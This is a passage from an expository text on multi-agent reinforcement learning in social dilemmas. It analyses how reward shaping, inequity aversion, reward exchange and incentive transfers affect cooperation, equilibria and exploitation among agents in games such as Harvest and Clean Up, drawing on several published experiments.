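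Finally, the games have only two states and two labelled actions, so they can be solved exactly, whereas an agent in Harvest has to discover what restraint is before it can compare returns. In *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, Huang, Cao and Wang (2020) moved towards larger problems, using groups of three or more on a network and an actor–critic learner that approximates its returns. Compared with two decision rules that don't learn, learning raised cooperation in weak dilemmas and lowered it in strong ones. Even in the two-state game, stability means only that agents already near a policy will stay there. Always defecting is also stable, so the stability conditions can show that cooperation would last but not that learners will reach it.

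## Equilibrium analysis of changes to the reward

Designers can also change the training reward and leave the simulated world as it is. An equilibrium depends only on how each agent's return would differ if it alone switched policy, so the many reward changes that add the same amount to the return from every one of an agent's policies don't affect which policies are equilibria. Other changes make mutual cooperation an equilibrium but leave mutual defection as one too. The strongest changes make cooperating the better choice whatever the other agents do.

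### Changes that leave the equilibria alone

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of its policies. Adding a constant at every step doesn't change it either, as long as the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts.

In a one-shot game, a bonus that depends only on what the others do doesn't change the equilibria either. Raising b from 2 to 200 in the donation game makes mutual cooperation far more valuable, but a selfish player still loses 1 by cooperating, because its choice doesn't affect whether it receives b.

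A bonus for a partner's cooperation can change which policies are stable when the partner can respond later. In the two-state game with b_A = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.45, "cooperate in A, defect in B" is unstable for selfish agents because γb_A is 0.9, which is less than c. If each agent gets a bonus of 0.3 whenever its partner cooperates, the product rises to 0.45 × 2.3 = 1.035, and the policy becomes stable. The same bonus doesn't change an agent's incentives against a partner that always cooperates, because the agent receives the bonus whether or not it cooperates itself.

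Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria alone even in games with many states. Designers use it to speed up learning when the game's own rewards are rare. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states they consider more promising. When the world moves from s to s′, agent i receives an extra

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

Each potential enters the discounted sum with a plus sign on arrival in a state and a minus sign on leaving it, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this cancellation to prove that shaping any number of agents leaves the equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations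 for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the same result and add a converse: a shaping term that isn't potential-based may change the equilibria of some game, though not necessarily of every game. The potential of any state that ends the episode must be zero, since otherwise agents could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

The two-state game shows why this kind of shaping can't deter exploitation by changing incentives. Let Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0, with γ = 0.45. Staying in A brings −5.5 and moving from A to B brings −10, so defecting carries an immediate penalty of 4.5. In the next round, a pair that returns from B to A gets +4.5, while a pair that stayed in A gets another −5.5. That difference of 10, discounted by one round, is 4.5, which cancels the penalty. An agent that stays in B forever also recovers the full 4.5, because it avoids −5.5 in every later round. A designer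 who used the cleanliness of the river in Clean Up as a potential would therefore leave the incentive to free-ride unchanged.

Learners with shaped rewards may still settle on a different equilibrium than they would without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by each state's potential. These initial values influence which actions an agent tries, and one agent's exploration changes what all the others experience.

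They tested this with two Q-learners in a short coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe route worth 9 or lead both agents to a state where matching actions earned 10 and mismatched actions lost 10. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so are both ways of matching. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. Shaping with potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured mismatching lowered it to about zero, but the agents took the safe route instead, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when it earned a plain bonus that didn't come from a potential.

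Potential-based shaping leaves the agents' incentives unchanged, so if it stops exploitation in an experiment, it does so by changing how they learn. This can work only if the game already has a cooperative equilibrium, which the one-shot prisoner's dilemma lacks. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the early proofs are also limited to potentials that stay fixed during learning.

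### Inequity aversion: a second equilibrium

An inequity-averse agent loses training reward when its payoff differs from the payoffs of others. In a one-shot game with two players, whose payoffs are $x_i$ and $x_j$, its training reward is

$$u_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

where α is the penalty for each point by which the agent is behind and β the penalty for each point by which it is ahead. Demir and colleagues give the version for Markov games, which compares smoothed totals of recent rewards and averages the penalties over the other agents.

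In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1, a difference of 3. The penalties lower the defector's training reward to 2 − 3β and the cooperator's to −1 − 3α. When both players cooperate or both defect, their payoffs are equal and there is no penalty.

| Training reward | No aversion | α = 0, β = 0.5 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
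|---|---|---|---|
| Defect on a cooperator | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate with a defector | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Greed | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fear | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Greed disappears once β exceeds 1/3, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Fear remains for all values of α and β, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The training rewards now form a stag hunt, although the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

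Inequity aversion works like reward exchange only for the agent that is ahead. That agent's training reward is (1 − β)x_i + βx_j, the same as under reward exchange with s = 1 − β. For an agent that is behind, it is (1 + α)x_i − αx_j, which gives the partner's payoff a negative weight. An agent that cooperates with a defector ends up behind, so the benefit to its partner counts against cooperating or, if α is zero, doesn't count at all.

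The penalty for being behind makes cooperation harder to reach. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, an agent does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3. With α = 1, that probability must be above 0.89. In both cases, defecting is the better reply to a partner that is equally likely to cooperate or defect, which makes mutual defection the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is risk-dominant here only if β exceeds α + 2/3. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the higher payoffs.

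The same penalty also protects the agent from a selfish partner that always defects. Against such a partner, an inequity-averse agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 − 3α by cooperating, so it learns to defect. In this game, inequity aversion doesn't lead to lasting exploitation, even if only one agent has it.

### Making cooperation dominant

An action is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the others do. Making cooperation dominant therefore removes fear as well as greed. Two measures describe how much weight agents must give to each other's payoffs, but only one requires cooperation to be dominant.

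*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds w times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest w at which some equilibrium where nobody randomises gives the highest possible total. If mutual cooperation is the only outcome with the highest total, the level equals the largest ratio of a player's gain from defecting alone to the group's loss. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a lone defector gains 1 and the total falls from 2 to 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

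Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define the self-interest level s* as the largest share of its own payoff that each agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant. As before, the other agents divide the rest equally. In the donation game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so its training reward changes by

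$$-sc + (1-s)b$$

This is positive if s is below

$$s^* = \frac{b}{b+c}$$

For b = 2 and c = 1, s* is 0.667, and at exactly this value the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The partner's action doesn't appear in the calculation, so when cooperating is the better choice, it is better against both a cooperator and a defector. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change s*, because the agents reason backwards from the last round.

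Adding w times the total payoff gives a player's own payoff a weight of 1 + w and its partner's a weight of w. In a two-player game, this is equivalent to keeping a share s = (1 + w)/(1 + 2w), so the two measures can be compared.

| Game | Selfishness level w | Equivalent s | Self-interest level s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Donation game (b = 2, c = 1) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
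| Chicken | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |

The measures give different results for the Stag Hunt. Its selfishness level is zero because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but a player that expects its partner to defect still does better by defecting. Removing that incentive requires each player to give up more than a third of its own payoff.

Larger groups can make cooperation harder, depending on how the benefit is shared. If the other n − 1 players divide a benefit of b among themselves, the self-interest level s* is b/[b + c(n − 1)]. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is 0.5 for three players and 0.25 for seven. If every other player gets the full b instead, s* remains b/(b + c) in groups of any size. In this second game, with the same b and c, the selfishness level falls from 1 with two players to 1/7 with five, and Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes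 less acute. But each agent can still keep only two thirds of its own payoff. The selfishness level falls because the same w applies to a total that includes more players.

Agents can keep more of their own reward if they share only with those whose choices affect them. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which three players sit in a ring, and cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises one neighbour's by 3. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, s* is 0.6. If each player shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep 0.75, whatever the size of the ring. The reward change needed for cooperation therefore depends on whose choices affect whom, which is part of the environment.

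### Easier to keep, harder to reach

When cooperation affects the state of the world, the s at which cooperation lasts can differ from the s at which it begins. In the two-state game with b_A = 2, b_B = 1.1, c = 1 and γ = 0.45, always cooperating is stable up to s = 0.717. Now suppose that both agents are in the degraded state B and both defect. A defecting partner keeps the world in B, so an agent that starts cooperating changes its training reward only by

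$$-s + 1.1(1-s)$$

which is positive if s is below 0.524.

| | World fixed in A | State depends on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation lasts if | s < 0.667 | s < 0.717 |
| Agents leave established defection if | s < 0.667 | s < 0.524 |

The same environment dynamics make cooperation easier to keep but harder to reach. At s = 0.6, agents that start by defecting learn to cooperate in the fixed world but stay in B in the changing one. A designer could lower s to 0.5, keep it there until both agents cooperate, and then raise it to 0.7.

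The measured self-interest level therefore depends on how training starts. In their later work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues start with agents that have learned selfishly and then reduce s in steps. For a pair stuck in B, this procedure would find the lower threshold, 0.524, although cooperation would last at values of s well above it.

### How a reward change can create exploitation

So far, both agents have had the same training rule. Suppose instead that one agent has s = 0.5 and the other stays at s = 1 in the one-shot donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The first agent's s is below the threshold of 0.667, so cooperating is dominant for it and raises its training reward by 0.5. Defecting is dominant for the second agent.

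| s of each agent | Only equilibrium | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both defect | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1 | First cooperates, second defects | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both cooperate | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The first agent gets −1 and the second gets 2, whereas each would get 1 under mutual cooperation, so the second agent exploits the first. The rules of the game haven't changed, and neither agent has failed to learn. The first agent keeps cooperating because its training reward is the average of the two payoffs, which is 0.5 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. Its training reward has risen even though its payoff has fallen. Neither agent can increase its training reward by changing only its own policy, so further training won't end the exploitation.

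Total payoff rises from 0 to 1 as the exploitation appears, so it can't be used to detect exploitation. The same thing happens in larger groups. In the five-player public goods game, in which the fund doubles contributions, selfish players contribute nothing and have a total payoff of 5. Suppose four of them have s below 0.4, which is enough to make them contribute, and the fifth is selfish. The total is then 9, close to the 10 they would get under full cooperation. But the four contributors get 1.6 each and the fifth player gets 2.6, compared with 2 each if everyone contributed.

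Willis and colleagues criticise reward shaping for often leaving the source of the additional rewards unexplained. This criticism applies to the agents with s = 0.5 and s = 1, whose training rewards add up to 2.5 while their payoffs add up to 1.

If players differ, exploitation can appear even when they all have the same training rule. In the prison example from Demir and colleagues, where one player's previous conviction adds five years to every sentence, mutual defection is the only equilibrium for selfish players.

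If both players are inequity-averse, with the same α and β, the player with the conviction has another reason to defect. It is always behind, and defecting takes a year off its own sentence and adds two to the other player's, which narrows the difference by three years. The other player is always ahead, so defecting would widen the difference by three years. If β exceeds 1/3, the penalty for this outweighs the year it would save. The only equilibrium is then for the player without the conviction to cooperate and the other to defect. As shown earlier, the player with the conviction exploits the other in that outcome. Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each player's results before comparing them, so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Both players then score 0.67 under mutual cooperation, so neither incurs an inequity penalty.

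Even a pure team reward can lead to exploitation when the highest total requires someone to defect. Willis and colleagues give a three-player example in which everyone gets 2 if all cooperate. If one defects, it gets 4 and the two cooperators get 1.5 each, so the total rises from 6 to 7. Agents that maximise the total will therefore include a defector, but the shared reward doesn't determine which player it is. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that a shared reward preserves the best total but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions the agents will select.

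Unequal payoff scales can determine which agent gets exploited. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by a constant greater than 1 doesn't change the equilibria when agents are selfish, but when they share rewards, it gives that agent's payoffs more weight in everyone's training reward. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, multiplying the first player's payoffs by four makes the total 15 if both cooperate and 16 if only the first defects. If both players are trained on this total, the first player's dominant action is to defect and the second's is to cooperate. The first player then gets 16 instead of the 12 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the second gets 0 instead of 3.

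## Experiments that change the reward and keep the environment

Researchers can't solve Harvest or Clean Up analytically, so they test reward changes by training agents. They keep the map, the regrowth rules and the number of agents fixed, change the training reward and compare what the agents learn. Most of these experiments report the group's total payoff first. As in the example of the one-sided altruist, that total can rise just as exploitation begins, so researchers also need to examine each agent's payoff separately.

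### Lowering self-interest in steps

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level s* in three Melting Pot games: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy in small steps to favour actions that led to more reward than expected. Each agent had its own neural network, so agents could learn different roles.

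The researchers began training with one agent and added the others one at a time, with every agent maximising only its own payoff. They then lowered s in nine steps. An agent's own payoff counted 20 times as much as any one other agent's at the first step, and the same amount at the last. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

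Willis and colleagues start from selfish policies to make the test hard. They reason that if agents that have learned to over-harvest become restrained once s falls far enough, then learners will probably come to cooperate from any starting point.

In the selfish phase of Commons Harvest, a lone agent gathered more than any larger group did. Groups of two, three and four kept the apples growing in all five seeds, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. All agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so the agent that picks an apple bears less of it as the group grows. Agents that picked more gained at first, but the others followed and soon the field was bare, so the outcome was mutual defection rather than exploitation.

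Lowering s reversed the collapse. The table gives the group's total payoff per episode near the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| s | Weight of own payoff to one other's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 : 1 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
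| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 4 : 3 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The lower value in each range is the largest s that worked, and the upper value is the next one they tried.

The weights in the second column let us express these thresholds in apples. If an agent gives up c apples by holding back and the other six gain b apples in total, its training reward rises if b/c is greater than the ratio of the weights. In Commons Harvest, training succeeded at a ratio of 2.5 and failed at 3. If incentives alone decided the outcome, each apple an agent gave up there would bring the others between 2.5 and 3 apples in total. The corresponding range for Clean Up is 2 to 2.5. These figures are rough because the return on restraint depends on how many apples are left and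 on what the other agents are doing.

### What five seeds can support

The researchers used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single control, to decide which values of s worked. Their control was the value with the highest average total, and they counted another value as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. They estimated s* as the largest s that didn't count as worse.

There is little doubt about the upper limit in Commons Harvest, because the total at s = 0.33 was barely more than half the best total (p = 0.01). The upper limit in Clean Up is much less certain. There, s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so it would have passed with the more usual cut-off of 0.05, and the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Clean Up requires more sharing than Commons Harvest.

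Finding no difference with five seeds is also weak evidence that none exists. With fewer seeds, it is harder to show that a value of s is worse, so a high value passes more easily. More seeds could lower the estimates for this reason alone. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that more seeds or longer training might change the results slightly.

The averages also hide differences between groups. In Commons Harvest at s = 0.46, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Apples are the only source of payoff, so no total can be negative, and a spread that wide means some groups had largely recovered while others were gathering almost nothing. All five groups had recovered at s = 0.29, but some recovered at higher values of s.

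"Recovered" here is relative to the best total that seven agents reached, which was still lower than what a single agent gathered alone. With a team reward, all seven would have had a higher training reward if one had used the lone agent's policy and the other six had stood idle in a corner, but they didn't learn to do this.

Another complication is that the agents had trained for longer by the time they reached the lower values of s. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they took policies trained alone, put seven of them together and held s fixed throughout. Selfish agents failed to reach the cooperative outcome in either game. Agents trained at s* and agents with a team reward both reached it, and those trained at s* did best. The researchers suggest that a team reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped.

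Agents with an s slightly above the estimated range also learned to cooperate in this second experiment, but more slowly. As in the two-state game, cooperation can last at values of s too high to make agents with an established habit of defecting start to cooperate. The published s* is therefore a threshold for escaping selfish policies, and the threshold is higher for agents that haven't yet learned any habits from training with others.

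### Externality Mushrooms: low payoffs without a dilemma

The third game appears to set each agent's interest against the group's. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four agents. Eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Agents trained together from the start, each on its own reward, ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and did badly.

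The total payoff fell slightly as s fell, although reward exchange should have raised it. To find out why, Willis and colleagues mixed the red-eaters with agents that had come through the gradual training and ate more green mushrooms. Agents generally earned more for themselves with the gradually trained policy. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gets a share of the reward when others eat the new ones. The total payoff was highest with one red-eater in the group, so the game isn't a social dilemma by their definition, which requires that cooperation always benefit the group.

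PPO had missed the better strategy because the reward for it arrived many steps later and through other agents' actions. Gradual training, which starts with a small group and adds agents, avoided this problem. An agent gets the full reward of 2 for a green mushroom when it is alone, and 1 when it has a single companion, the same as for a red mushroom. It therefore learns to eat green mushrooms while their immediate reward is high, and keeps eating them as the group grows.

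Poor payoffs under selfish training don't prove that the reward is at fault. These selfish agents could have increased their own rewards by changing their behavior, but they didn't learn to. Without the second set of policies, selfish rewards would have seemed to be the cause of the poor result.

### The agent that does the cleaning

In Clean Up, the group's total reward can rise while one agent loses out. In a recording of one of the five groups before reward exchange, three of the seven agents clean the river at the start of an episode, leave to eat as soon as apples appear, and return when pollution has stopped apples from growing. In the recording made after training, one of those three cleans full time and picks no apples.

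The cleaner's payoff is zero. If its group had the average total for s = 0.25, which is 4,613 apples, the other six agents would have about 769 each. If all seven took turns and produced the same total, each would have 659. The others exploit the cleaner because they get more than they would by taking turns, while it gets far less. It keeps cleaning because an eighth of what they pick counts towards its training reward, about 577 in this example. Willis and colleagues describe this agent from a single recording, so how often such a specialist appears is unknown.

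Pairs of agents show the same pattern over more runs. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained two agents in a hard version of Clean Up in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. They compared four training rewards, with ten seeds for each, and called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. They report total payoff and an equality index, which for two agents is

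$$E = 1 - \frac{|R_1 - R_2|}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the payoffs of the two agents. From the total and E one can work out roughly what each agent got. The last two columns below are estimates of this kind, because they combine averages over ten runs.

| Training reward | Runs in which both clean | Runs in which one cleans | Total payoff | Higher payoff | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
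| Own payoff | 0 | 10 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Average of both payoffs | 0 | 10 | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 140 | 98 | 42 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 1 | 310 | 191 | 119 |

In a selfish pair, at least one agent has to clean or neither eats, much as in Chicken, and one of them ends up with the job. Training both agents on the average of their payoffs, a pure team reward, raised the total by half. The whole increase went to the free-rider, and the cleaner's payoff fell from about 20 to about 5. When both agents clean, they average 155 each. Neither agent in the selfish pairs got that much, but the free-rider got more than 155 with the team reward, so the change of reward turned an unequal outcome into exploitation.

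An experiment in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Two agents play CleanUp-Lite, a version of CleanUp on a grid of 20 squares. Pairs trained with QMIX, a method that maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs, earned a high total, but one agent received much more of it than the other.

The reward that Wei and colleagues designed avoids this by making an agent value the other's payoff less when the two are far apart. If an agent gets x and its partner gets y, the agent's training reward is

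$$u = \left(\alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) y^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At ρ = 1 this is ordinary reward exchange with s = α. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality. The pairs in the table had α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If a cleaner gets 5 apples and its partner gets 175, then under plain exchange with α = 0.3 the cleaner values that outcome at 124. It values an even split of the 180 apples at only 90, so it prefers to be the cleaner. With ρ = 0.2, it values the uneven outcome at about 76 and still values the even split at 90. Its partner's valuation of the uneven outcome drops from 56 to about 19, so both agents prefer to share the work.

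Varying α and ρ separately supports this account. As α fell, the agents cleaned more, but when α became very small, the work and the payoffs became very unequal. Lowering ρ made the split more even and had no clear effect on the pair's total cleaning.

This result depends on the environment, though. When every cleaning attempt succeeded, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. The split may have returned because one agent can then do more of the work alone. The combined reward also gave the highest total in Harvest, but that experiment used a single seed. Both agents in a pair always had the same training reward, so these experiments don't show how an agent trained on the combined reward would fare with a selfish partner.

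### A selfish agent among cooperators

Finding that out requires agents with different rewards in the same environment. Willis and colleagues come close to this with their Schelling diagrams. They mixed policies trained at s = 1 with policies trained at s* in every proportion, and ran 225 episodes of each mixture without further learning. In Commons Harvest, the selfish policy always earned more than the cooperative one, however many of the other agents cooperated. Replacing a cooperator with a defector also always lowered the group's total reward.

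Those two findings together establish exploitation. One selfish agent among six cooperators gets more than it would under full cooperation, but the total is smaller, so the six must get less on average. The cooperative policies that reward exchange produced are therefore safe only if everyone was trained the same way. The evidence comes from one training run of each kind, and because the agents were no longer learning, it doesn't show whether the cooperators would eventually have responded.

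In Clean Up, the selfish policies also cleaned the river, but the cooperative ones started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. A "defector" in that diagram is therefore an agent that cleans late.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues varied how many agents in a group were inequity-averse, meaning penalized for being ahead of the others or for being behind them. The penalty for being ahead promoted cooperation only when enough agents had it. The penalty for being behind worked even when few agents had it, because those agents punished defectors immediately. The penalty for being ahead was more effective in public goods games such as Clean Up, while the penalty for being behind was more effective in shared-resource games such as Harvest.

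The likely reason for the difference is that the two penalties change different agents' incentives. A penalty for being ahead restrains the agent that has it but doesn't affect a selfish free-rider. An agent penalized for being behind has a reason to fine the free-rider, which reduces the free-rider's own payoff. Even in groups where all five agents were penalized for being ahead, two of them did most of the cleaning.

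Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalty for being ahead, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalty had worked partly by giving agents prompt feedback on which actions mattered. Changing the reward can therefore improve outcomes by making learning easier as well as by changing agents' incentives.

Eight years later, Morri and colleagues ran a more direct test. They paired a committed cooperator with a selfish learner, a PPO agent that maximises its own payoff, and reported each agent's payoff averaged over the last five episodes of training. The cooperator learns the value of each action from its own payoff alone, then adds an estimate of the value to its partner, which it gets by swapping the two players' actions in its own value function. Its policy maximises the sum, so in effect it gives weight to its partner's interests without ever seeing the partner's payoff,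 although strictly speaking its reward is unchanged.

| Game | Each agent under mutual cooperation | Cooperator | Selfish PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 10 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the familiar payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperator was exploited by any definition. Two selfish PPO agents got an average payoff of 1 each. Making one of them a cooperator lowered its average to 0.7 and raised its partner's to 3.7, which increased the total from 2 to 4.4. These averages are about what we'd see if the cooperator always cooperated and its partner defected in three quarters of the rounds.

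In the other two games, the cooperator also scored less than the selfish agent, but the selfish agent scored less than it would have under mutual cooperation, so neither result counts as exploitation in the strict sense. That is unsurprising in Stag Hunt, which has no greed. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 9 against a partner who names 10 would earn 11, so a player can gain by exploiting a cooperator. The PPO agent averaged 8.5, so it did not learn to do this efficiently.

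Morri and colleagues then gave the cooperator a second, hostile policy and a rule for switching to it. The cooperator keeps a running tally of how much less reward it has received from its partner's actions than it would have from a cooperator's. When the tally passes a limit, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then goes back to cooperating. Against this agent, PPO learned to cooperate even though its reward was still only its own payoff, and the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma reached 5.99 out of a possible 6. A credible response to defection protected the cooperator, whose concern for its partner had made it easier to exploit.

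The advantage was less clear in CleanUp-Lite. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more when its partner could retaliate, but the total payoff was highest with the partner that always cooperated. The payoff was 18 with that partner, 16 with the switching agent and 14 for two PPO agents. This order is uncertain because the standard deviations were between 2 and 5, with only five runs each.

### Fairness when agents are unequal

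Under inequity aversion, a difference in payoffs counts as a sign that some agent has defected. The prison example showed that this can go wrong when one agent is at a disadvantage whatever it does. Demir and colleagues tested the problem with Q-learning agents, in ten trials per condition. In their version of Harvest, five of the ten agents earn 1.5 per apple and the other five earn 0.5, so the second group falls behind even if every agent picks the same number of apples.

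Selfish agents of both types stripped the field of apples, and the low earners fired their beams more often. With inequity aversion, which was meant to produce equality, the low earners, half of the group, stopped moving and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The penalties help explain this, because the weight on being behind was 3 and the weight on being ahead was 0.05. If all five high earners are one point ahead, a low earner loses about 1.67 points of training reward at every step, more than three times what it gets for an apple.

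They also tried social value orientation, a rule that McKee and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes the ratio of the others' average payoff to the agent's own, turns it into an angle, and penalises the agent for any distance from a target angle. A target of 45 degrees means equal payoffs. Under this rule, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners instead of withdrawing. Both types fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Knocking out an agent that is ahead narrows the payoff gap, so the fairness reward encouraged attacks on agents that might have done nothing wrong.

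Demir and colleagues then applied the rescaling they propose for the prison example to each agent's recent rewards. High earners were no longer out of the game more than low earners, and payoffs rose. In Coins, they gave one player a reward of 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Selfish players took every coin they could reach and averaged zero. Inequity aversion led to partial cooperation, and the player with the higher reward per coin cooperated less. With the corrected inequity aversion, both players learned to collect only their own coins.

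Besides the rescaling, the corrected rewards multiply the penalties by a separate factor for each type of agent, ranging from 4 to 13.5 in the inequity-averse version, and let agents estimate others' payoffs from what they can see or hear from their neighbours. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the improvement due to fairness from the improvement due to larger penalties. All agents in a group used the same method, so there was no selfish newcomer here either. An agent that ignored the fairness penalty would have faced partners that left its coins alone.

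### Incentives that agents pay each other

A designer can also let the agents reward and penalise one another, but it is hard to decide how large these incentives should be. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that incentives that work at one scale of payoffs can fail at another, even when the dilemma is otherwise the same.

One method has agents exchange tokens of a fixed size x. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators end up with R + 2x each. If only one cooperates, it gets S + x and the defector gets T − x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if x is at least (T − R)/3, and against a defector if x is at least P − S. In the game studied, T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so x must be at least 1, which is the value the method uses. If all the payoffs were multiplied by five, x would have to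 be at least 5, and a token of 1 would be too small to remove either greed (the incentive to defect against a cooperator) or fear (the incentive to defect against a defector).

The experiments ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. During training, they multiplied everyone's payoffs by a factor that rose steadily to 5, decayed towards zero, jumped to 10 and above, or oscillated. The fixed token maintained cooperation only in Harvest with the steady rise. In all other cases cooperation fell, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives.

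The algebra explains only part of this. When payoffs shrink, a token of 1 is more than large enough, so cooperation should be safe, but it still declined. Something in how the agents learned or decided when to send tokens must also have failed.

Inequity aversion did badly in their prisoner's dilemma at every payoff scale because β, the penalty for being ahead, was too small. As in the donation game, β must exceed 1/3 to remove greed, but the experiment used 0.05, the value suggested for Hughes and colleagues' grid worlds. Rescaling the payoffs makes no difference because the penalties scale with them. Reward exchange's threshold s* also stays the same when everybody's payoffs double.

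DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, ties the reward transfers between agents to their payoffs. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest payoff to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average payoff minus that number, and the difference is added to the first agent's training reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. When one agent defects on a cooperator, the exchange swaps their rewards, so the defector learns from S and the cooperator from T. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, even if the payoffs are multiplied by any positive number. In the experiments, cooperation changed little when payoffs rose, shrank or jumped, and dipped only briefly when they oscillated.

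All of this assumes that the defector announces its payoff. Altmann and colleagues also analyze, in theory, the case where it doesn't, and there the defector keeps T and the cooperator keeps S, as in the original game. They argue that an agent that stays out of the exchange gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the exchange's benefits. But T is the highest payoff in the game, so a selfish newcomer would have no reason to join. They concede that no scheme based on what agents report about themselves can punish an agent that always defects and never reports, and their experiments don't include one.

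The DRIVE agent should at least be able to protect itself. When its partner stays out of the exchange, its training reward is its own payoff, which is −3 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects, so it should learn to defect. The drawback is that the pair returns to mutual defection. An agent whose training reward always includes its partner's payoff lacks this protection.

### Two ways to prevent the same collapse

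Neither selfish rewards nor a group of seven was enough on its own to cause the collapse in Commons Harvest. In the same experiment, Willis and colleagues trained groups of two, three and four agents on the same selfish reward, in the same field and with the same learner, and the apples lasted in every seed. Seven agents also kept the field going at s = 0.29.

The collapse in that world can therefore be prevented either by lowering s, which changes only the training reward, or by removing three agents, which changes only the environment. When an experiment varies only the reward, any difference in outcome must come from the reward. Such an experiment can't show that a different field or a smaller group would have needed the same change in reward.

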